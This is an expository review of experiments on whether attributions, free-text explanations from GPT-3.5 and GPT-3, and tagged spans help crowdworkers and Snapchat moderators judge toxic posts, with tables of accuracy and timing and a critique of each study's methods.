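In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) examined a classifier's mistakes using token attribution, which scores each word or part of a word by its influence on the verdict. A tool can highlight the words with the highest scores. The classifier was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained on reader comments from news sites. It was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments, but calling every comment harmless would have been right on 92%. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and flagged 118 harmless ones.

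Dhara and Sheth used two methods to calculate the attributions. Shapley Additive Explanations estimates how much each word adds to the score when combined with different selections of the other words. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a blank input to the comment and adds up each word's effect at each step. In false alarms, the attribution tended to fall on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term, while in toxic comments that were missed, it was weak and spread over many words.

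This pattern could explain why highlights had opposite effects on the two kinds of error in the Wikipedia experiment. If a tool flags a harmless post because of one swear word and highlights that word, a moderator can see that the verdict is based on very little and reject it. If the tool misses an implied insult, it has nothing distinct to highlight, so the moderator gets no hint of the error. This link is only a hypothesis, because Dhara and Sheth chose a few examples from one dataset, did not count how often each pattern occurred, and did not show the attributions to moderators.

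They recommend attributions mainly for auditing classifiers. Someone who inspects many false alarms may notice that the same word keeps causing them, even if no single highlight would have improved a decision. Lai and colleagues tested a related use with 240 crowdworkers, who wrote keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity model. Highlights and a list of the model's most frequently marked words helped them find good rules more efficiently.

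To help a moderator judge a single subtle post, the display has to show how the words imply an insult. Tagged spans, which Calabrese and colleagues tested at Snapchat, show part of this by labelling what each passage does, such as naming the target. A free-text explanation like those in *BIASX* can state the whole assumption, which in the comment about the box is that women are weak.

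## Free-text explanations of implied bias, tested on subtle posts

The main test of free-text explanations in moderation is the *BIASX* experiment, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2023. They asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and showed some of them a short note on what each post implied. Notes written by the researchers made participants more accurate on difficult posts, while notes written by the language model GPT-3.5 produced no overall gain. The reason the researchers' notes worked is less certain, because each note also revealed the right answer.

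### Naming the group and the stereotype

The explanations follow the format of *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), which records what a post implies about a social group. One of its examples, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", contains no insult, but most readers take it to imply that women are less qualified. For each post, crowdworkers answered up to seven questions. They judged whether the post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, whether it was lewd, and whether it concerned a group or only an individual. If it concerned a group, they also named the group, wrote the stereotype in a few words, and judged whether the author seemed to belong to the group. The dataset contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, each with answers from three people.

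*BIASX* uses two of the seven answers, the targeted group and the stereotype. For "It's too heavy for you", an explanation would name women as the group and "too weak to carry heavy things" as the stereotype. This format leaves out the intent of the post's author and whether the author belongs to the group, although both can change how a moderator should read the post. For example, a word that is a slur from an outsider may be friendly between members of the group. The crowdworkers also found group membership hard to judge, and their agreement on it was only 0.17, not far above chance.

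The original format leaves the group and the stereotype blank for harmless posts, so Zhang and colleagues gave "N/A" as the group and added a short reason why the post is acceptable. Their example for the complaint about the rain is "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". A moderator therefore gets a reason for either verdict, which the highlights in the Wikipedia experiment could not provide.

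### Explanations by GPT-3.5 and by the researchers

The researchers generated explanations with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), using a prompt that contained six example posts, three toxic and three harmless. Each example listed the post, a verdict on whether it was offensive, the targeted group and an explanation, in that order. The prompt ended with a new post, and the model filled in the other three fields. The researchers always took the model's most probable verdict but allowed a little randomness in the group and the explanation.

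The order of the fields matters because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. Once GPT-3.5 had labeled a post not offensive, it generated an explanation of why the post was harmless. Participants did not see the label, but the explanation depended on it, much as Hive's explanations depend on a severity score. GPT-3.5's explanations were incorrect for four of the ten difficult toxic posts and one of the ten difficult harmless posts.

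That was already an improvement on earlier models. Sap and colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) to fill in the whole format. The models were fairly good at judging whether a post was offensive, but they often wrote a stock stereotype about the group instead of what the post implied. In one post, the writer was bothered by all-female casts but had never noticed the hundreds of films without women. The model named no group or stereotype for that post.

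For comparison, Zhang and colleagues discussed the 30 test posts and wrote their own explanations, which they call expert explanations. These agreed with the answer key on every post because the same researchers had also checked the key.

### Thirty posts and four groups of participants

The researchers took their posts from the dataset by Sap and colleagues. To find difficult ones, they trained a classifier on the dataset and looked at the posts it got wrong. They discarded the mislabeled ones and kept ten toxic and ten harmless posts. They then added ten easy posts, five with slurs or open hatred and five with ordinary remarks. Choosing posts that a classifier misjudges makes the test more like a review queue.

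The participants were experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had each completed at least 5,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. After four rounds of training, they had to label two straightforward posts correctly without help, and 603 of 731 did so. Of these, 490 took part. The researchers excluded 36 who failed the check questions when they came up again during the task, which left 454 participants instead of the planned 492.

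Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups, each with about 113 people if the split was even. The first group saw only the posts. The second also saw whom GPT-3.5 had named as the target of each post, the third saw GPT-3.5's full explanation, and the fourth saw the expert explanation. Everyone labelled the same 30 posts as "Allow", "Lenient", "Moderate" or "Block".

Participants without explanations also had some help with subtle posts. In the instructions, Zhang and colleagues told everyone that "Moderate" includes dark jokes, positive stereotypes and microaggressions (small everyday slights), and illustrated the task with a remark telling a girl that nobody expects her to know where something is. The experiment therefore measured what an explanation adds for people who have just read a reminder to look for implied stereotypes.

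### Effects on accuracy

| Display | Difficult toxic posts | Difficult harmless posts | Easy posts | All 30 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the difficult toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the difficult harmless ones. They did not help with the easy posts. Over the whole task, participants with expert explanations got about 1.4 more posts right out of 30, on average.

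GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the difficult toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 points on the difficult harmless ones. The abstract mentions only the gain. Neither change is strong evidence of a real effect, because two groups of this size could easily differ by about 4 points by chance, even on the generous assumption that every decision was independent. The gains from expert explanations are larger than this margin.

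Errors in GPT-3.5's explanations can account for the small gain on toxic posts. If the six correct explanations had helped as much as expert ones did on average (7.2 points), they would have raised accuracy over the ten posts by 0.6 × 7.2 = 4.3 points. The actual gain was 2.4 points, so the four wrong explanations would have lowered accuracy over the ten posts by 1.9 points, which is an average of nearly 5 points on those four posts.

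The same reasoning fails for the harmless posts. Nine of those ten explanations were correct. If they had helped as much as expert ones, accuracy would have risen by 0.9 × 7.7 = 6.9 points, but it fell by 2.1. The one wrong explanation could account for this 9-point difference only if it lowered accuracy on its post by 90 points, which is hardly possible. So even GPT-3.5's correct explanations of harmless posts must have been less useful than the experts'. The way the researchers scored decisions suggests a reason.

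### Two ways of counting a correct decision

Zhang and colleagues used two measures of accuracy. One, described earlier, merges the four levels into two, toxic and non-toxic. The results in the table above appear to use a stricter measure, which requires the exact level. The merged scores are higher:

| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct | Participants with GPT-3.5 explanations | Participants with expert explanations |
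|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Difficult harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All 30 | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

On difficult toxic posts, participants given expert explanations scored 4.8 points higher than those given GPT-3.5 explanations on the strict measure, and 7.7 points higher on the merged one. The two figures count different things, so they don't contradict each other.

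For harmless posts, the difference goes the other way. Expert explanations were ahead by 9.8 points on the strict measure but by only 2.4 on the merged one. Participants in both groups recognised harmless posts about equally often, so most of the advantage of expert explanations came from the choice between "Allow" and "Lenient". The wording may explain this, because "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" closely resembles the definition of "Lenient", which covers swearing without prejudice. If the experts worded their other explanations in the same way, participants could simply match the explanation to the level.

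A platform would care more about errors across the merged boundary. Under the experiment's rules, users could choose to hide "Lenient" posts from their feed, while "Moderate" posts carried a warning about hateful content. Confusing "Allow" with "Lenient" therefore does little damage, but labelling the complaint about the rain "Moderate" would accuse its author of prejudice. Zhang and colleagues give merged scores only for the two groups with full explanations, so it is unclear how much of the 7.2-point gain came from recognising more toxic posts and how much from choosing the right level for posts that participants would have recognised as toxic anyway.

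### One post where explanations helped and one where they misled

One of the difficult toxic posts claims that a person is "still a man" under the makeup and clothes, which Zhang and colleagues count as a stereotype about transgender people. Among participants who saw no explanation, 39.7% flagged the post. The share rose to 60.2% with GPT-3.5's explanation and to 58.1% with one written by an expert. The two explanations helped about equally, but about 40% of participants in each group still did not flag the post.

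For another toxic post, GPT-3.5 generated an explanation that described the content as harmless. Of the participants who read this explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw the post alone. On balance, over-reliance on the explanation led about one participant in six to misjudge the post, a fall of 15.6 points in accuracy. With about 113 people in each group, the true fall could be anywhere from about 3 to 28 points.

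The researchers picked both posts as illustrations, so neither shows the typical size of an effect. Each set has only ten posts, so a 20-point gain on one post raises the set's average by 2 points, nearly as much as GPT-3.5's whole gain on difficult toxic posts.

### Time and mental demand

Participants without explanations took a median of 10.6 seconds per post. In each of the other three conditions, the median was between 14.6 and 15.0 seconds, about 40% longer. Participants who saw only the name of the targeted group took about as long as those who saw a full explanation, even though the name added just one or two words.

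Participants who had seen only the group name were also more likely to agree, in a survey afterwards, that the task was mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% in each of the groups with full explanations). Someone who sees the word "women" beside the comment about the box still has to work out what the comment implies about women, whereas a full explanation states it. All of these participants had some kind of help, so the survey doesn't show that explanations make moderation easier than it is without any.

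About 77% of participants who saw GPT-3.5's explanations and 78% of those who saw expert ones agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, but only the expert explanations clearly raised accuracy. A platform that tested such a tool by asking its moderators whether they found it useful could easily overrate it.

### Did explanations make participants think more slowly?

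*BIASX* draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes between fast and slow thinking. The idea goes back to William James in 1890, and Daniel Kahneman popularised it in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Zhang and colleagues expected that explaining a post's implied meaning would make moderators stop and reason about the post, leading to better decisions.

The researchers see the longer decision times as evidence of such reasoning. They argue that participants who saw only the targeted group could not have needed four seconds to read one or two words, so they must have spent the time thinking. This is plausible, but the thinking did not improve their decisions. Their overall accuracy was the same as without help, and on easy posts it was the lowest of the four groups. They may have spent the extra time trying to understand the display. Participants in the Wikipedia experiment also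 took longer when they saw a prediction, without becoming more accurate. The researchers also say in a footnote that "thinking slow" need not take more time. If so, the longer times are weak evidence for it, because unchanged times would also have been consistent with the theory.

Participants could also have done better by simply following the explanations. An explanation that names a group and a stereotype implies that the post is toxic, and one that describes no prejudice implies that it is harmless, so participants could choose the matching label without thinking about the post. The experiment could not separate this from deeper thought because no group saw only the verdict, "toxic" or "harmless". If the experts' verdicts alone had raised accuracy as much as their explanations did, the reasons would have added nothing to accuracy.

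Participants who saw only the targeted group had nearly the same hint as those who saw GPT-3.5's full explanations, because a named group suggests that the post is toxic and "N/A" suggests that it is harmless. Both sets of participants had almost the same overall accuracy, 61.7% and 61.8% respectively, so spelling out the stereotype in GPT-3.5's explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. It is unknown whether the same is true of the experts' explanations, because no participants saw a targeted group that the experts had named.

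Participants also had a reason to follow the explanations. The consent form described the study as a test of whether "a model's predictions" could make moderators' work simpler. The instructions warned that the researchers might reject work if a participant's labels "consistently disagree with the other annotators". For people whose access to future tasks depends on their approval rate, the explanation was a useful clue to what others would answer. Sap and colleagues had expected free-text explanations to increase trust in a machine's predictions, which is closer to compliance than to independent reasoning.

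Later work on a different task shows how strongly people can follow suggestions given without reasons. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. They adopted many of these, and their final labels differed significantly from those of people who worked without help. On the main set of conversations, they averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for people without help, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People can therefore take longer and still follow suggestions, which weakens the case for reading the longer times in *BIASX* as deliberation. However, theme labelling can have several defensible answers, and people may resist a wrong verdict on a toxic post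 more firmly.

The best evidence that participants didn't simply comply with the explanations is that they often rejected correct ones. Every expert explanation was correct, so following them all would have given a score of 100% on the merged measure. Participants scored 64.1% on difficult toxic posts, so they went against a correct explanation in more than a third of those decisions.

A minority of compliant participants could still have produced the whole gain. Suppose people would have recognised 57% of these posts as toxic without help. If one participant in six copied the explanation every time and the others ignored it, the group would score about 64%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the actual share recognised without help, but a score well below 100% cannot rule out compliance as the cause of the improvement.

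Explanations may also have supplied knowledge that participants lacked. One test post is a joke that depends on knowing about Hurricane Katrina and who its victims were. A participant who doesn't get the reference won't find the insult by thinking harder, but an explanation makes it obvious. This would help moderators even if the explanations didn't make them think more slowly and they didn't trust them blindly.

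Compliance, deliberation and new knowledge probably all played a part. Their results differ only when an explanation is wrong. A moderator who reasons about the post may notice that GPT-3.5 has missed the insult, while one who copies the verdict will repeat the mistake. At least some participants did not notice the mistake on the post where accuracy fell to 39.8%.

### Choice of posts, disputable labels and politics

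With 454 participants, the results probably do not depend much on who took part, but they may depend a good deal on the posts, because there were only ten of each kind. Zhang and colleagues used a small, fixed set partly because good examples are hard to find and the labels in existing datasets contain many errors.

Not all of the difficult toxic posts are subtle. One makes an openly racist comparison between Robert Mugabe, then a well-known African politician, and apes. It is in the set because the classifier missed it. The difficult harmless posts mostly swear, complain about other people or make jokes. None quotes a slur to condemn it or uses one as a friendly word within a group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations would prevent the wrongful removal of posts that use slurs in these ways, for which the missing information about the author matters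 most.

The labels of subtle posts are also open to dispute. In the original dataset, two people who read the same post agreed 76% of the time on whether it was offensive, or 0.51 after correcting for chance. Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, treat subtle sexism as a question with no single right answer. They collected 101 scenarios from online forums and asked 104 people and four language models whether each was sexist and why. Some answers sided with the person affected, some with the person who had spoken or acted, and some combined several viewpoints.

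An explanation in the *BIASX* format gives only one reading of a post. The stranger who commented on the box might say that he was worried about the woman's back, and a moderator who reads only the stereotype will not see that defence. The reading also depends on the model. Aoyagui and colleagues found that GPT-3 was less likely to label a scenario sexist, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often gave the answer that it depends, and Llama 3.1 more often produced arguments from the victim's viewpoint. Replacing the model could therefore change moderators' decisions even if the platform's policy stayed the same.

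This may be one reason so many participants rejected correct explanations. A *BIASX* explanation can convince someone that the joke about Alabama implies inbreeding, but it doesn't establish whether the rules cover that implication.

Participants' politics made a bigger difference than the explanations. On difficult toxic posts, strongly liberal participants matched the key 53.5% of the time and strongly conservative ones 39.5%. This 14-point gap was about twice the gain from expert explanations. The gap was almost as large on easy posts, at 87.7% versus 74.3%, so disagreement over subtle meanings can't fully account for it. The strict measure would count someone who chose "Moderate" for an open slur as wrong, so some of the gap may reflect different views on how harshly to treat a post that both sides consider toxic. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether explanations could narrow the gap.

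About 82% of the crowdworkers who labeled the original dataset were white, as were about 80% of the experiment's participants. All the posts were in English, and the definition of a minority was American. Members of the groups that the posts demean therefore had relatively little influence on the labels or the results, although they might have noticed implications that others missed.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with new posts or a newer model. The closest test with working moderators is the Snapchat study by Calabrese and colleagues, in which moderators often ignored generic explanations.

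## How an explanation for the wrong verdict changes judgments

In *BIASX*, participants saw a wrong explanation only where GPT-3.5 misread a post. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, produced wrong explanations on purpose. They had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write explanations supporting both possible verdicts on each of 100 tweets, and asked crowdworkers how hateful the tweets were. Ratings generally moved towards the verdict the explanation supported, by up to half a point on a five-point scale. When participants saw both explanations, average ratings hardly changed. The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but this figure is much less reliable.

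### Three prompts and eight displays

The tweets came from HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Wang and colleagues used only tweets with "hateful" and "normal" labels. They drew 25 at random from each of four groups: three votes for normal, two for normal, two for hateful, and three for hateful. By majority vote, 50 tweets were normal and 50 hateful, but the labellers had disagreed on half of the 100 tweets.

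The researchers used three prompts. The "why" prompt told GPT-3 to explain why a tweet was hateful, or why it was not. The step-by-step prompt made the same request but began the model's answer with "Let's think step-by-step", which produced longer explanations. The context prompt asked only for the context of the tweet and did not mention a verdict. Each prompt included four example explanations, which the researchers had chosen partly because they were persuasive.

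One tweet suggests that people "maybe ban the nazis" before worrying about its author's posts. When the prompt labeled the tweet hateful, GPT-3 generated the strained argument that it plays down Nazi ideology. When the prompt labeled it non-hateful, the model generated the more natural reading, that the author wants Nazis banned first.

GPT-3 did not choose the verdicts, so the experiment shows how wrong explanations affect people but not how often a moderation tool would produce them.

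The researchers tested eight displays: the tweet alone, four with a one-sided explanation, two with both sides, and one with context. They collected three ratings for each tweet in each display, or 2,400 in total, from 2,400 participants, so each person apparently rated a single tweet. Different people took part in each of the three rounds. The first round showed no explanations, the second showed one-sided ones, and the third showed both sides or context. All participants lived in the United States and had to solve a simple sum as an attention check.

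Each participant saw only one tweet, so they could not learn from experience how often the explanations were wrong. They also had to rate the explanation's fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness, so they probably paid more attention to it than a busy moderator would. A moderator who reads hundreds of explanations might become more sceptical of them or stop checking them.

### Ratings followed the explanation

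The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (non-hateful) to 5 (hateful).

| Display | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both of these | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, not hateful | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both of these | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context | 2.82 | 4.05 |

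A short explanation for the wrong verdict raised the ratings of harmless tweets from 3.16 to 3.64 and lowered those of hateful tweets from 3.96 to 3.57. Both changes were statistically significant. A short explanation for the right verdict changed the ratings of harmless tweets by a similar amount, lowering them to 2.73, but barely changed those of hateful tweets. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants already considered those tweets hateful. That cannot be the whole reason, because the step-by-step explanations raised the ratings of the same tweets to 4.39.

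Step-by-step explanations for the wrong verdict had smaller effects, neither of them significant. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had to construct convoluted arguments to defend hateful tweets and that participants found them unsound. The ratings don't support this, because participants rated the step-by-step defences of hateful tweets as sounder than the short ones (2.88 versus 2.35 out of 5 on average), yet the short ones changed their judgements more. The difference between the two effects may also be due to chance.

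Participants' ratings of how persuasive an explanation was poorly predicted how much it changed their judgments. They gave the short defences of hateful tweets 2.33 for persuasiveness, the lowest of any one-sided explanation, but these still lowered hatefulness ratings by 0.39 points. Perhaps most participants rejected the argument and a few changed their minds a lot. For harmless tweets, participants found the short explanation for the wrong verdict more persuasive (3.37) than the one for the right verdict (3.03). Some of these tweets contain slurs, which make "hateful" the easier verdict to defend.

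"Right" and "wrong" here mean agreement with HateXplain's labels, which are open to doubt. When shown no explanation, participants rated the supposedly harmless tweets above the midpoint of the scale on average. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) lists a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46 among HateXplain's annotators. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that a single annotator contributed to about 28% of the dataset's final labels.

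The context explanations lowered the ratings of harmless tweets too, although the prompt had not mentioned a verdict. The size of this effect is uncertain because the published table contains an error. It lists the change as −0.24, but the averages, 3.16 and 2.82, differ by 0.34. For hateful tweets, it lists +0.11, but the averages differ by 0.09. By either measure, context moved the ratings of both groups in the right direction.

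### Did explanations mislead people about 20% of tweets?

To count misclassifications, Wang and colleagues treated ratings of 1 or 2 as "non-hateful" and ratings of 4 or 5 as "hateful", then took the majority of each tweet's three ratings. They counted a tweet as misclassified if this label differed from its label in the first round, which had no explanations. A change therefore counted as an error even if it made the label match HateXplain's.

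The comparison is also between different groups of people. Without an explanation, three participants rated the tweet about banning Nazis 2, 2 and 4, so it was labeled "non-hateful". With the short explanation of why it was hateful, three others rated it 4, 1 and 4, so it was labeled "hateful". The explanation may have persuaded one of them, or the second group may have included one more person who disliked the tweet.

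A simple calculation shows how often this could happen by chance. Suppose that a share *q* of all people would call a tweet hateful, and ignore ratings of 3. The probability that a panel of three reaches the verdict "hateful" is

*M* = 3*q*² − 2*q*³

and the probability that two separate panels reach different verdicts is 2*M*(1 − *M*). If 80% of people would call the tweet hateful, *M* is 0.896, and two panels disagree 19% of the time without any explanation. At 90% the figure is 5%, and at 70% it is 34%. If half of the tweets were at 90% and half at 70%, about 20% of all labels would change. That is a plausible mixture for a set in which half of the tweets had split the original annotators.

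Other datasets show similar disagreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral with an agreement of 0.50. Experienced moderators also disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which the moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with one another on 29% of removed posts.

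Some labels would have changed even if the same people had labelled the comments again. Gordon and colleagues examined a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw, which included 100,696 repeated labels from annotators who had labelled the same comment more than once. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, these annotators contradicted their own earlier label 29.1% of the time.

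The researchers used such figures to estimate how often a label differs from the one that the person would usually give. If that probability is *p*, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is unusual:

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For *r* = 0.291, *p* is about 0.18. Across the whole dataset, *p* averaged 0.122, so a person's two labels would differ up to about 21% of the time. Much of the disagreement between people remained after the researchers removed this noise. A classifier that always gave the majority's verdict would still have missed about half of the "toxic" labels that reflected a person's stable opinion.

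Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing directly in *Consistency is Key*. Sixteen crowdworkers judged whether 50 texts were offensive and judged them again two weeks later. Their two answers matched 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. The sample was small. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so the results are most relevant to the half of Wang and colleagues' tweets that annotators had also disagreed about.

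People can be much more consistent than this. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), one annotator relabelled 500 French comments and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time, despite having marked nearly 10% of the cases as uncertain. But those comments were not chosen for being contentious, and the annotator knew the task well, whereas Wang and colleagues' participants saw one tweet and a short definition of hatefulness.

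A changed label is not necessarily a mistake either. The annotators of *ToxiREX* reviewed their disagreements and corrected errors. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that the annotators had understood the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

Chance is unlikely to explain all the results. Random differences between participants would raise ratings as often as lower them, but the significant changes in the averages were all towards the verdict that the explanation defended. Fewer labels also changed with some displays than with others. The results for the context display look more like noise. Wang and colleagues report that many hateful tweets became "non-hateful" with context, yet the average rating of hateful tweets rose slightly. To find out how many labels the explanations changed, the researchers would have needed a second group of participants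 who saw the tweets alone. The share of labels that differed between the two unaided groups could have been a baseline for the 20%.

### Showing both sides

Wang and colleagues recommend showing moderators the arguments for both verdicts side by side. When participants saw both, their average ratings stayed within 0.03 points of the unaided averages for harmless tweets and within 0.15 for hateful ones. Participants may have weighed the arguments and kept their opinion, or hardly read them. Some may also have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, which would leave the average unchanged.

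None of these would be an improvement in judgement. If two-sided explanations helped people tell hateful tweets from harmless ones, the ratings of the two kinds of tweet would move further apart. Without help, the gap was 0.80 points. The next table gives the gap for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation shown | Short | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Always for the right verdict | 1.21 | 1.70 |
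| Always for the wrong verdict | −0.07 | 0.56 |
| For both verdicts | 0.83 | 0.98 |

With short explanations for the wrong verdict, participants rated harmless tweets slightly higher than hateful ones, so the gap between the two disappeared. Showing explanations for both verdicts restored the gap, but it was barely larger than when people judged without help. The long version did a little better, though the improvement is small enough to be chance. Context produced a gap of about 1.2 points, as large as short explanations for the right verdict did, without requiring a model to identify that verdict. This is surprising because context had the lowest quality ratings of any display, and the result would need to be repeated with more tweets.

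Wang and colleagues counted a label as an error if it differed from the one given without aid, so a display that everybody ignored would have scored well. They found fewer changed labels with the long two-sided explanation. That result is equally consistent with careful judgement and with the explanation having no influence. A later section describes a fact-checking experiment in which people also saw arguments for both sides.

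Two-sided text also gives up the benefit of a correct explanation, so its value depends on how often the tool is right. If a tool showed one short explanation and chose the right verdict for a share *r* of posts, the average gap would be

1.21 × *r* − 0.07 × (1 − *r*)

This equals the two-sided gap of 0.83 when *r* is about 70%. Above that accuracy, one-sided explanations would separate the tweets better than two-sided ones, and below it they would do worse. For the step-by-step versions, the break-even point is only about 37%. These figures are rough because each average rests on about 150 ratings. They also assume that the tool errs equally often on hateful and harmless posts, and that people react the same way to posts that are hard for it to classify. Still, the results for the short versions suggest that showing both sides is most useful in a review queue of unclear cases, like the hypothetical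 one in which the model was right 60% of the time.

Reading both sides takes time. The step-by-step version averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short two-sided version and 28 for context. At 240 words a minute, 173 words take about 43 seconds to read, more than twice as long as the professionals at Snapchat spent on a whole post on average. Wang and colleagues gave participants up to 45 minutes for the survey with two explanations.

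Of the 300 people who received the long version of the balanced display, 69 did not scroll to the end. The "hateful" explanation came first, so some of them may have read only that side. When the researchers left out these 69 ratings, the number of changed labels fell further. They took this as a sign that reading both sides helps, but the exclusion left only 231 ratings for 100 tweets, so many tweets had fewer than three. Two ratings can tie, and a tie produces no majority that could differ from the first round. The exclusion also removed the less careful participants from this display only.

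Wang and colleagues want to develop shorter explanations. Their 75-word version already took less than half as long to read, but readers still changed a significant number of labels.

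## Professional moderators at Snapchat

The participants in the experiments above were crowdworkers who had only just learned the rules they applied. Professional moderators know their rules well and judge hundreds of posts a day, so they may gain less from an explanation. In a study presented in August 2024, Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 working moderators at Snapchat with and without two kinds of explanation. Showing the text of the rule made no difference to their speed. Tags marking the role of each part of the post saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Neither kind changed accuracy significantly. The researchers did not test free-text explanations like those in *BIASX*.

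### Policy labels and tagged spans

For the invented post "Pensioners are snails", the first display would show moderators only the post and two answers, violation or no violation. The second adds a policy label, which is the pre-written text of the rule the post is said to break. Snapchat's internal rules are confidential, so the published illustration uses a generic paragraph defining hate speech as content that demeans people for their race, religion, age or any of a dozen other characteristics. A moderator would see the same paragraph next to an insult about somebody's religion.

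The third display tags parts of the post. "Pensioners" would have two tags, "target" and "protected characteristic" (a trait the rules cover, here age), and "are snails" would have the tag "dehumanising comparison". A legend lists the tags.

The tags go back to Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, who broke a moderation policy down into intents and slots. An intent is a kind of violation, such as dehumanisation, and the slots are the parts a post must contain to count as one. If a slot is empty, or if the author rejects the hateful statement, the post does not break the rule. Three invented posts show how this works:

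| Post | Target | Protected characteristic | Dehumanising comparison | Rejection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pensioners are snails" | Pensioners | Pensioners | are snails | none | violation |
| "My neighbour is a snail" | My neighbour | none | is a snail | none | no violation |
| "Pensioners are snails? Rubbish" | Pensioners | Pensioners | are snails | Rubbish | no violation |

The tags handle most of the matching between the rule and the post, but only if the post contains the necessary words. The comment "It's too heavy for you" has no words that name women or express an insult, so those slots would stay empty and the comment would count as harmless.

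### The design of the experiment

The posts came from PLEAD, the dataset of 3,535 English posts that accompanied the 2022 paper. PLEAD took them from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), for which trained annotators tried to write posts that a hate speech classifier would misclassify. In later rounds, the annotators adapted material from real hate sites. The posts therefore imitate online hate, but they are not a sample of what people post on Snapchat.

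Each moderator judged 2,400 different posts in three blocks of 800, with a different display for each block. Eight moderators started with the post alone, eight with policy labels and nine with tagged spans. The researchers rotated the blocks so that no display would benefit from an easier set of posts. The moderators received no training beyond an example of each display. The researchers told them their times were being recorded, and asked them to judge the post and ignore whether the explanation was correct.

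The researchers based the explanations on tags from the dataset's human annotations and added a controlled number of errors. They did not use a model's tags because the best published model scored only 53 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tags, and such frequent errors would have hidden any benefit of correct explanations. In each block, 80% of the posts were violations with a correct explanation, 10% were violations with a wrong explanation, and 10% were harmless posts wrongly explained as violations.

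The researchers edited the errors by hand to make them believable. In one harmless post, a woman repeats an insult about women and then says "Shut up" to anyone who believes it. The researchers removed the tag that marked "Shut up" as a rejection, and the remaining tags made the insult look like her own. In total, 20% of the explanations were wrong, but only those for the harmless posts pointed to the wrong verdict, so a moderator who trusted a wrong explanation of a real violation would still have given the right answer.

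### Seconds saved per post

Without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. These differences are much larger than any likely effect of a display. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives each person a separate baseline. In simplified form:

time = moderator's baseline + *a* × length of post + *b* (if the display has an explanation) + random variation

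The number *b* is the effect of the explanation after allowing for slow readers and long posts. The researchers fitted the model with and without *b* to test whether including it improved the fit by more than chance would. They left out each moderator's first 20 posts with each display, as well as unusually long or short times.

| Display | Effect on time per post | Moderators faster | No clear change | Moderators slower |
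|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy label | +0.02 s (p = .94) | 5 (20%) | 13 (52%) | 7 (28%) |
| Tagged spans | −1.34 s (p < .001) | 9 (36%) | 13 (52%) | 3 (12%) |

Each estimate has a margin of ±0.32 seconds, evidently a standard error. The true saving from tagged spans is therefore probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds, and policy labels could still save or add about half a second. These ranges may be too narrow, because in the model a display changes everyone's time by the same amount, and the moderators seem to have reacted differently from one another.

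The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Saving 1.34 seconds on each would raise the rate from 198 to 214 posts an hour. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* cites an estimate that platform moderators process 600 to 800 items a day, so the saving would total 13 to 18 minutes a day. This assumes the same saving per item for images and video, which most of Snapchat's moderators usually review and which the study did not cover.

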